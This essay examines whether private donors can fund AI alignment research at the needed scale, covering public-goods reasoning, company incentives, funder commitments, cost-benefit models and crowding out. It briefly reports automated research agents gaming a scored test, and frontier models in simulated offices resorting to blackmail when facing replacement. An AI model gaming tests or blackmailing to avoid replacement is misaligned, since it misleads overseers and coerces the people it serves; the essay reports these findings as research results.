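# Can private philanthropy sustain alignment research at the needed scale?

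## Why alignment research needs funders, and who they are

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it happens inside frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable AI models. The rest happens in universities, nonprofits and government institutes, which have little to sell and need outside funding. A small number of wealthy donors have provided most of that funding since the early 2000s. Private giving to AI safety passed a billion dollars in 2026, though AI safety also includes evaluations, security, policy and training programmes.

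Alignment research does not obviously need donations. Frontier companies are rich, and they presumably want AI that does what people ask of it.

### What a project involves

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is an account of one small project. The problem behind it is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used stand-ins: a weak model took the place of the human supervisor, and a stronger model took the place of the system under supervision. The weak model labelled training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. They then measured how far the student had outgrown its teacher:

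performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is what the strong model scores when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the strong model scores 65% when it learns from the teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a shared forum and a server that returned scores. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Their best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues,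 reports that one of the methods produced a gain too small to tell from noise when tried on a commercial model. Some agents also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.

A human researcher costs more than that, though not vastly more. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship for people entering the field, with a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power. Each fellow therefore costs roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing power, not counting the mentor's time. Computing power is nearly half the cost even for a junior researcher who works mainly with open models and public interfaces.

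The balance is moving further towards compute. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, from deception to privacy violations, and its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. Agents can keep working on these problems because each attempt can be scored. Wen and colleagues want to automate work on such problems so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones.

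### Why companies stop short

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a developer bears the whole cost of a safety measure while the benefit spreads to everyone, so each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. AI Impacts (2016) had already listed reducing existential risk, alongside eradicating disease, among the global public goods that the world supplies only partly or not at all.

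Suppose a way of detecting deception in AI models costs $5 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but none of them will pay for it alone, because a company funds research only when its own gain exceeds the cost. Donors and governments are needed to fund projects like this, where the total gain to society exceeds the cost but no single company's gain does.

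The argument covers only research that others can use. A company can prevent its rivals from using a method by keeping it secret, and the method is then an ordinary business asset that protects only that company's customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models spending on ordinary product safety, leaving catastrophe aside. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training that helps only itself, or the provider can pay for training that helps them all. In the model, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because they are competing with one another. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the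 value its safety work creates.

Tsoy's model counts only accidents that hurt the firms themselves through lost reputation or penalties, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The shortfall therefore appears even without counting harm to outsiders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. That competitive pressure applies to findings that would slow a company down, since a laboratory that discovers a serious flaw in its own model loses time on top of the money it spent on the research. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled such a race between firms, and UChicago News summarized their conclusion in the headline *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

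The case for donors is nearly all theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that empirical evidence on underinvestment in AI safety is scarce. There is also a dispute about what kind of research alignment is. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that go partly to others, which is the standard case for public grants, but nobody knows how much of the remaining research is exploratory and how much is incremental engineering. If most of it is incremental, companies will do much of it on their own and the case for donors will be weaker.

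### What companies pay for anyway

Markets already supply a fair amount of alignment research, though they neglect some kinds. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release.

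Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to work out which. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven areas. For each area they asked whether the work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Eight of the areas show the pattern:

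| Research area | Share of papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | More helpful chatbots that embarrass it less often |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | 24% | An edge in hiring, and clues to building better models |
| Robustness to strange or hostile inputs | 13% | Customers in fields that need high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Evidence to show regulators and customers |
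| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% | Little, since the remedies may make AI agents less valuable |
| Safety by design (for example, systems with mathematical proofs of safety) | 3% | Nothing soon |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1% | Little, and a risk of alarm, regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0% | Some usefulness, but failures are hard to pin on one company |

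Training on human feedback is at the top because researchers developed it as a safety technique and it also made chatbots much better products.

Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms to move slowly without outside money. The forecast about model organisms has not held up well. Anthropic now lists them among the subjects of its fellowship, and its fellows have put 16 frontier models from several companies into simulated offices, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic might continue such work against its commercial interest, but they left the convictions of company leaders out of their analysis because they thought profit would probably weigh more as the stakes grew. Research that a company does out of conviction is closer to a donation than to a business expense, and new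 management or a bad year could end it.

Companies have good reasons to pay for evaluations, but also to make them easy to pass. An outside firm hired by a company also has reason to be lenient, because the company can switch to a less strict one. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluations however much companies spend. Even where companies spend heavily on an area, whether donors can leave it alone depends on whether the companies have a stake in the results.

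### Donors, companies and governments

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that frontier laboratories are best placed for work that needs their newest models and a lot of compute, while outside teams are better at conceptual and theoretical work, including ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. OpenAI has an interest in describing the division of labour this way, but the description fits Delaney and colleagues' count fairly well. Companies cannot offer research that is independent of them, and their commitments can be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for aligning superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

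Philanthropists don't have to persuade shareholders or voters, so they can decide quickly and fund an unfashionable idea years before it has commercial or political support. They can also be patient. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, for a decade the field's largest funder, committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. But a grant does not give researchers access to a company's unreleased models, and even a large fortune is small compared with a frontier company's computing budget. Funding also lasts only as long as the donor's wealth and interest.

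Governments could in principle spend more than any other funder, and they can require access to models by law. They can also fund work with no foreseeable product. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, which falls in the safety-by-design category that companies mostly neglect. But public money usually arrives more slowly, and its priorities shift with politics. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

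In practice, the three kinds of money mix. The British institute set up the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that also draws on philanthropy. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million but has no say in who receives its grants, which are typically £50,000 to £1 million.

### How the field came to lean on a few people

The field's first organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2005 it had turned to the risks of AI. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford. There was hardly any grant money for the subject, and no industry yet had a stake in it.

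In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico, and Open Philanthropy began to fund the field soon afterwards. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its yearly giving to technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017 and about $82 million in 2021, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

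A second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, operated only from February to November 2022. Governments began funding the field in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and Canada and Australia have since done the same. By then the field had already grown around one main funder, Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganised into funds that other donors can join, apparently to share the cost with them.

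### Enough money, and money that lasts

Much of that early giving went to field-building, which is spending meant to create a research field. It covers training, jobs, institutions, journals and meetings as well as research projects. Companies also fund field-building. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time. The fellowship enlarges the field, but it also moves people from the independent part of the field into a company.

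Crowding out happens when money from one source causes another source to give less. If a donor gives $10 million for work on robustness and companies respond by cutting $4 million of their own, the field gains $6 million. Crowding in happens when one source's money causes another to give more. Research on AI control, which aims to keep a model harmless even if it is misaligned, may be an example. Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the approach. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control in 2024 and predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed its promise. Anthropic's fellowship now includes it. It is hard to prove whether the donation caused this, and economists who have measured such effects in other sciences have also found it hard to separate cause from coincidence.

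Absorptive capacity, the amount of new money a field can spend well in a year, also matters. It depends on the supply of researchers, managers, grantmakers and computing. Wen and colleagues write that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Where that holds, doubling the budget will not double the research. Automated researchers at $22 an hour could raise this limit considerably, at least for problems where results can be clearly scored, though someone still has to design the tests and check the results.

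Adequacy is whether usable funding meets a stated estimate of need and reaches work that companies would not pay for. A pledge that nobody can spend yet is not usable. Resilience is how much of the research would continue if a main funder left, lost its wealth or changed its aims. One very large gift can make a field's funding adequate but less resilient. For example, a field might spend $100 million a year, $60 million of it from one donor. If that donor leaves and others add $15 million, the field keeps 55% of its budget. It may keep less than 55% of its research, because laboratories that lose their staff do not recover when funding returns.

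## How much is spent now and how much is needed

The main private funders of AI safety committed about $570 million in 2025 and expect to commit about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals sum the rows of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the field's other funders last updated on November 1, 2026. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and many of the list's entries are its best guesses. The right-hand column shows how firm each 2026 figure is.

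| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess; it was finalising at least $130M in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
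| Astralis Foundation | not reported | $100M | A target; it had raised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | A guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants up to November, extended to a full year |
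| GTR AI Safety Fund | not reported | $10M | One year of a €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations up to November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | Mostly leftover money from its predecessor |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

### How solid the totals are

In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's higher figure, $409 million, is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists lag well behind actual commitments. In the autumn they showed only $287 million for 2026 and omitted the $160 million that Coefficient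 Giving had announced in July for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Some of the smaller rows include money for other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, but only about $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Macroscopic's $100 million also funds animal welfare.

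The same dollar can also be counted twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own, so some of that money may be counted both when Coefficient Giving commits it and when BlueDot passes it on. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and that money is probably included in two rows of the table. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly change the overall picture, and it is probably right, because the funders that pass on other funders' money are small. Adding grantees' announcements as well would make the error larger. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) is one such announcement, from a research nonprofit whose backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

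Funders also commit money faster than they pay it out. Coefficient Giving recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants add more than $138 million to total commitments but provide only about $58 million a year. The gap is widest when giving is growing fast, as it is now. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

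A more cautious total for 2026 is about $1.47 billion. It counts the OpenAI Foundation at $130 million and Astralis at $60 million, keeps Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and leaves out BlueDot. Coefficient Giving's share of that total is 68%, compared with 54% if every funder in the table gives what Manifund expects. Its 2025 share was 69% using its own figure, or 72% using Manifund's. So the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving only if the other funders give what they have said they will. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons.

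Figures for past spending are no more certain. Manifund's database of past grants, Trace, listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing. Trace lists $47 million of giving for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it.

### The technical part

Much AI safety funding goes to work other than alignment research. Coefficient Giving's Technical AI Safety team granted a little over $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing for people who want to train as grantmakers there. That is 43% of the total Coefficient Giving reports for the year, or 37% of the total by Manifund's count. The rest went to security, field-building and, by Manifund's count, policy and other catastrophic risks.

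Other funders publish less about how they divide their money. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research, nearly all of it technical. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and on building the field in Asia and Europe. Tallinn's priorities include data-centre certification, liability laws and speed limits on AI development. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and model safety.

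If the whole field divided its money between technical and other work as Coefficient Giving does, technical work received a little over $200 million in 2025 and will receive between $540 million and $800 million in 2026. The 2026 figure could be higher, since some of the year's largest grants went to technical groups. "Technical AI safety" is broader than alignment research because it includes some work on evaluations and on robustness to misuse.

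### What a cost-benefit model implies

Governments decide how much to spend on road safety by putting a value on the lives a measure would save. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to one life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

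In the model, a typical person splits income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the chance of catastrophe is

risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ·e^(−as)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, which Jones sets at one half. The effectiveness of spending is *a*. Jones sets its value by assuming that half of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. Over a ten-year period, that makes *a* equal to 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.

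The value of life also has to be in units of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of average American consumption. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old will have lived a quarter of their remaining 40 years, which reduces the value of their life by a quarter, to 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year reduces it further, to about 122.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good buying safety as it would have done as consumption. With Jones's numbers the condition is

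e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² ≈ 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side grows with spending because the easiest reductions in risk are bought first. The right side shrinks because people miss each further dollar of consumption more. At a share of 10%, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 3.4, so more spending is worthwhile. At 20%, they are 4.0 and 2.7, so that share is too high. The two sides are equal at 15.8%, where both are 3.0. For the United States, that would be about $4.9 trillion a year.

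Jones then varies the inputs one at a time:

| Input (baseline) | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10M) | $5M | 8.3% | $15M | 20.2% |
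| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future generations counted (none) | – | – | one | 29.5% |

Counting a single future generation, no larger than the present one, nearly doubles the best share to spend, the largest change from the baseline. Among the inputs that concern AI itself, the size of the risk and the portion of it that money can remove matter most. Each moves the best share by about 15 percentage points across the range Jones tries. The model multiplies these two inputs together, so doubting that the danger is real has the same effect as doubting that research can reduce it. The best share falls if spending is very effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk, and also if it is ineffective, because the money is better spent on something else.

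The best share of GDP to spend can also be zero. When the number in front of (1 − s)² is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, that happens if the risk is below about 0.24%, or if money could never remove more than about 12% of it. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, Jones found that the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

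However, the March 2025 calculation has a units problem, because it counts ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's own figures, removing *all* of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, so the spending would cost over two and a half times as much as the whole benefit is worth. Counting all ten years of cost reduces 4.23 to 0.42, and the best level of spending at the baseline becomes zero.

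This weakens Jones's conclusion less than one might expect, because 1% is a low estimate of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With the full cost included, a 5% risk justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. A 1% risk justifies a little under 3% if one future generation is counted. Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That much is justified for someone who shares the typical researcher's view of the risk or who cares about future people, but not for a purely selfish country facing a 1% risk.

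More fundamentally, nobody knows what the money would achieve. Jones assumed the effectiveness figure, which would be hard to measure by experiment. The model also covers every kind of protection, including defences against engineered viruses, so alignment research would get only part of any total.

One reply is that the returns don't need to be large. If each of about 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, spending a billion dollars is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risk, without any special concern for the distant future. This seems right as a reason to fund promising work, but it is much less useful for setting a budget, because the backers of almost any project can claim that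 it reduces risk by that much, and nobody can check.

### A third of the research budget

Other proposals name a budget share without first doing a valuation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The problems they list include interpretability, oversight and alignment testing, but also bias, defences against misuse and the assessment of risks to society. They reported that only 1% to 3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

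They reasoned that larger training runs reliably make AI more capable but don't reliably solve safety problems, which need their own research and possibly breakthroughs. The one-third figure is a judgment about priorities rather than an estimate of returns, and one could defend a fifth or a half in the same way.

Applying the share to today's companies takes some guesswork because none of them publishes a figure for exactly this kind of research. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending that year was for research and development. OpenAI's research budget would be about $8.5 billion if it were half of the Microsoft bill,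 which leaves out staff and other suppliers, and $17 billion if it were half of all costs. One-third of that budget was therefore somewhere between $2.8 billion and $5.7 billion.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and much larger. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's costs were therefore about $17.6 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate. According to Epoch AI, the company had projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for all of 2025, which implies spending of less than $10 billion.

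Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and the company's own use of its models. If research and development makes up 40% to 60% of Anthropic's total costs, one-third of its research and development spending is $9 billion to $14 billion a year. That is five to ten times what all the donors in Manifund's table combined are likely to commit in 2026.

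It is hard to say how far companies are from one-third. Gan reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. If that week was typical and spending is proportional to compute, Anthropic would need to increase its safety spending five- or sixfold to reach one-third. But 6% of its research budget is already $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, which probably exceeds everything the donors will commit this year. This makes it more important for donors to choose work that companies neglect, because they can add rather little to work that companies already fund.

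A company could reach a fixed share of one-third by relabelling work it already does, such as training chatbots on human feedback, as safety research. An inspector can measure how many chips a company uses far more easily than tell whether they are being used for safety or capability research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. If the work were public, outsiders could at least judge whether it was labelled correctly.

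Returns may also diminish. Gan's model starts with 5% of a company's compute going to safety, 50% to making AI more capable and 45% to customers. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it can come from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Under the one-third rule, safety would get a third of the 55% of compute that goes to both kinds of research, or 18.3% of all compute. With 3.7 times as much compute, safety research would produce 46% more safety knowledge each month. Gan assumed the square root rather than measuring it, but some pattern of this sort seems likely.

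Even so, the gain can be worthwhile. Gan finds that holding safety at 14.8% of compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early, starting at over a third of the total, cuts it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the size of these effects is only as reliable as that guess. When Gan starts from 25% instead, using more of the safety compute early lowers the risk to 14%.

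### Costing the work from below

Another way to estimate the need is to multiply the cost of one researcher by the number of researchers. Over a full year, the stipend in Anthropic's fellowship would come to about $200,000 and the compute to $180,000. The independent field and the company teams together had roughly 600 technical researchers in 2025. At fellowship rates, they would cost $228 million a year. That is close to the estimate of what donors gave to technical work in 2025, but the match is partly a coincidence, because companies pay some of these researchers and many of them earn far more than a fellow.

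Expanding the field would cost more per person. The Counterfactual, a blog that published a plan for spending billions on AI safety, suggests recruiting senior researchers from AI capabilities work, where most earn between $500,000 and $1 million. If the field grew to 2,000 researchers at those salaries, each with as much compute as a fellow, it would need $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion a year, excluding managers and offices.

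Automated research changes the sums. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested cost about $22 an hour. One agent working around the clock for a year therefore costs about $193,000, slightly less than a fellow's stipend. But a researcher can supervise many agents at once:

| Research workforce | Researchers | Agents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 researchers at fellowship rates | $0.23B | – | $0.23B |
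| The same, with 10 agents each | $0.23B | $1.2B | $1.4B |
| 2,000 researchers at senior salaries | $1.4–2.4B | – | $1.4–2.4B |
| The same, with 10 agents each | $1.4–2.4B | $3.9B | $5.2–6.2B |
| The same, with 100 agents each | $1.4–2.4B | $38.5B | $40–41B |

Compute is already the largest item at ten agents each, and at a hundred, salaries are a very small share of the total. The hourly cost could turn out higher or lower. Wen and colleagues' agents experimented on small models, and tests on frontier models would cost more, but the price of any given level of AI ability tends to fall. The chipmaker Nvidia has pledged compute that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. At $22 an hour, that would keep about 260 agents running continuously for the five years.

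A hundred agents per researcher may not be worth buying. A field that bought compute on this scale might make great progress on problems that a computer can score but very little on conceptual ones, such as working out what a good measurement would be. The costing covers the price of the labour but not the value of the results. Jones's model has the same gap, though the costing's assumptions are easier to check.

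### Whether more money would buy more research

All of these estimates assume that more money would produce more research. The Counterfactual disputes this, arguing that the field has only a few thousand people and that "the absorptive capacity for research funding doesn't exist." The blog would spend the first billions on media campaigns and lobbying instead. It counts 30 to 60 grantmakers in all of AI safety, and notes that three people at Coefficient Giving made $140 million in technical grants in a year. Coefficient Giving also describes staff time as the main limit on its growth.

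The recent evidence is more encouraging. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that one of its teams had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, while the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. That is a funder's assessment of its own work, made before the jump to a billion dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, presumably because it saw enough worth funding.

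Small applicants have plenty of ideas. A new fund called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026 for a pool of $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the fund supported 33. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. But most of these projects need tens of thousands of dollars, so funding all of them would use very little of a billion dollars. Spending large sums requires large organisations, which take years to build.

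Higher salaries can also raise spending without producing more research, if donors pay the same people more for the same work. Hiring from capability teams avoids this because it brings new people into the field. Hiring from a company's safety team mostly moves existing safety researchers between employers, though it may free them to publish things their former employer would not.

More money can't speed up some alignment work. New researchers need supervision, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and some failures will appear only when people use more capable models. In Gan's model, when nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, taking extra safety compute from capability research works better than taking it from customers, because slowing AI development leaves more time for that learning. In that case, part of what the field needs is more time, which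 donors can't buy with research grants.

Coefficient Giving treats the slowness as a reason to spend early. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same amount in two years. It also expects a wave of new donors, many of them probably with wealth from AI companies, and wants the field to be ready for them. Bengio and colleagues wrote more generally that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. The argument for spending early is persuasive up to roughly the point where grantmakers can no longer tell good projects from bad ones, but nobody has shown where that point is.

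Donors would not have to cover the whole gap between present spending and any of these estimates, because Jones's figure is for a country and the one-third share is for companies and governments. Donors most need an estimate for the kinds of research that companies leave alone, and nobody has produced one. Current funding for such research can be small. Five funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind, together offered up to $10 million in 2026 for multi-agent safety, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. The comparison below is therefore rough, but the low end of most of the estimates of need is already within donors' reach.

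| Yearly amount | Range | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | | |
| Donors' AI safety commitments, 2025 | $0.5–0.6B | Which of Coefficient Giving's totals one uses |
| Donors' AI safety commitments, 2026 | $1.5–1.9B | Whether smaller funders meet their targets |
| Technical part of the 2026 commitments | $0.5–0.8B | Whether the 2025 mix still holds |
| **Need** | | |
| Researchers and their compute | $0.2–2.4B | Number of researchers and their pay |
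| Researchers with 10 to 100 agents each | $1.4–41B | Agents per researcher |
| One-third of one frontier company's research budget | $3–14B | Which company, and which year |
| Jones's model for the United States, all costs included, at a risk of 1% to 10% | $0–4.9 trillion | Size of the risk that money can remove |

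## Does one source of research money displace another?

A billion dollars of new donations adds a billion dollars of research only if no other donor, government or company spends less as a result. Economists have studied this since at least the 1950s, mostly by asking whether government money reduces private giving or companies' own research spending. Their estimates range from nearly complete displacement to a modest increase in other funding.

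Donors who cut back when others give more will probably also step in when others give less. Crowding out therefore makes new money less useful but softens the loss of a funder, and crowding in does the opposite.

### A model in which taxes and gifts cancel out

The economist Peter Warr showed that when a government taxes donors and spends the money on the cause they support, they may cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) develops the general theory. In its model, each donor divides a budget between a public good and everything else, and cares how much of the public good there is in total but not who pays for it.

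Suppose alignment research has two donors, Ann with $100 million and Bob with $80 million. Each wants to make this product as large as possible:

money kept × total research

Ann can't change what Bob gives. She can only move her own money from one factor to the other, so the sum of the two factors stays the same, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Ann therefore gives until the money she has left equals total research:

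gift = (own budget − the other donor's gift) ÷ 2

Bob follows the same rule. Both gifts satisfy the rule when Ann gives $40 million and Bob gives $20 million. Research then gets $60 million, and Ann and Bob each have $60 million left.

| What happens ($ millions) | Ann gives | Bob gives | Others give | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob alone | 40 | 20 | – | 60 |
| The government taxes each $10M and spends it on research | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
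| $15M of Ann's wealth passes to Bob | 25 | 35 | – | 60 |
| The government taxes each $30M and spends it on research | 5 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| Other taxpayers provide $20M for research | 33.3 | 13.3 | 20 | 66.7 |
| A third donor arrives with $140M | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Ann leaves | – | 40 | – | 40 |

After the $10 million tax, Ann and Bob each give $10 million less, and everything else is as it was. A little algebra shows why. By the rule, twice the total research equals a donor's own budget plus whatever others contribute. Adding Ann's version to Bob's gives

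4 × total = 180 + total

so the total is 60. Their separate budgets have dropped out, and only the combined $180 million matters. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove the same for donors with other tastes, provided that people want more of the public good as they get richer. The money must move only among people who already give, and nobody may lose as much as they were giving.

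The $30 million tax violates the last condition because Bob was giving only $20 million. He stops giving but cannot give less than zero, so $60 million of taxes adds only $5 million to research funding.

The row in which other taxpayers fund the grant is closer to how governments fund alignment research, since most taxpayers donate nothing to it. The government's $20 million takes no money from Ann and Bob, so it is a windfall for them. They keep some of it by cutting their gifts by $13.3 million, which offsets two-thirds of the public money. A rich third donor has a similar effect, giving $60 million but increasing the field's total funding by only $20 million.

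If Ann leaves, Bob doubles his gift and replaces half of hers.

The model also shows why voluntary giving falls short. If Ann and Bob could make a binding agreement, they could each keep $45 million and together put $90 million into research. The product would then be 4,050 for each of them, compared with 3,600 when they decide separately. Without an agreement, each gives less and relies partly on the other's contribution.

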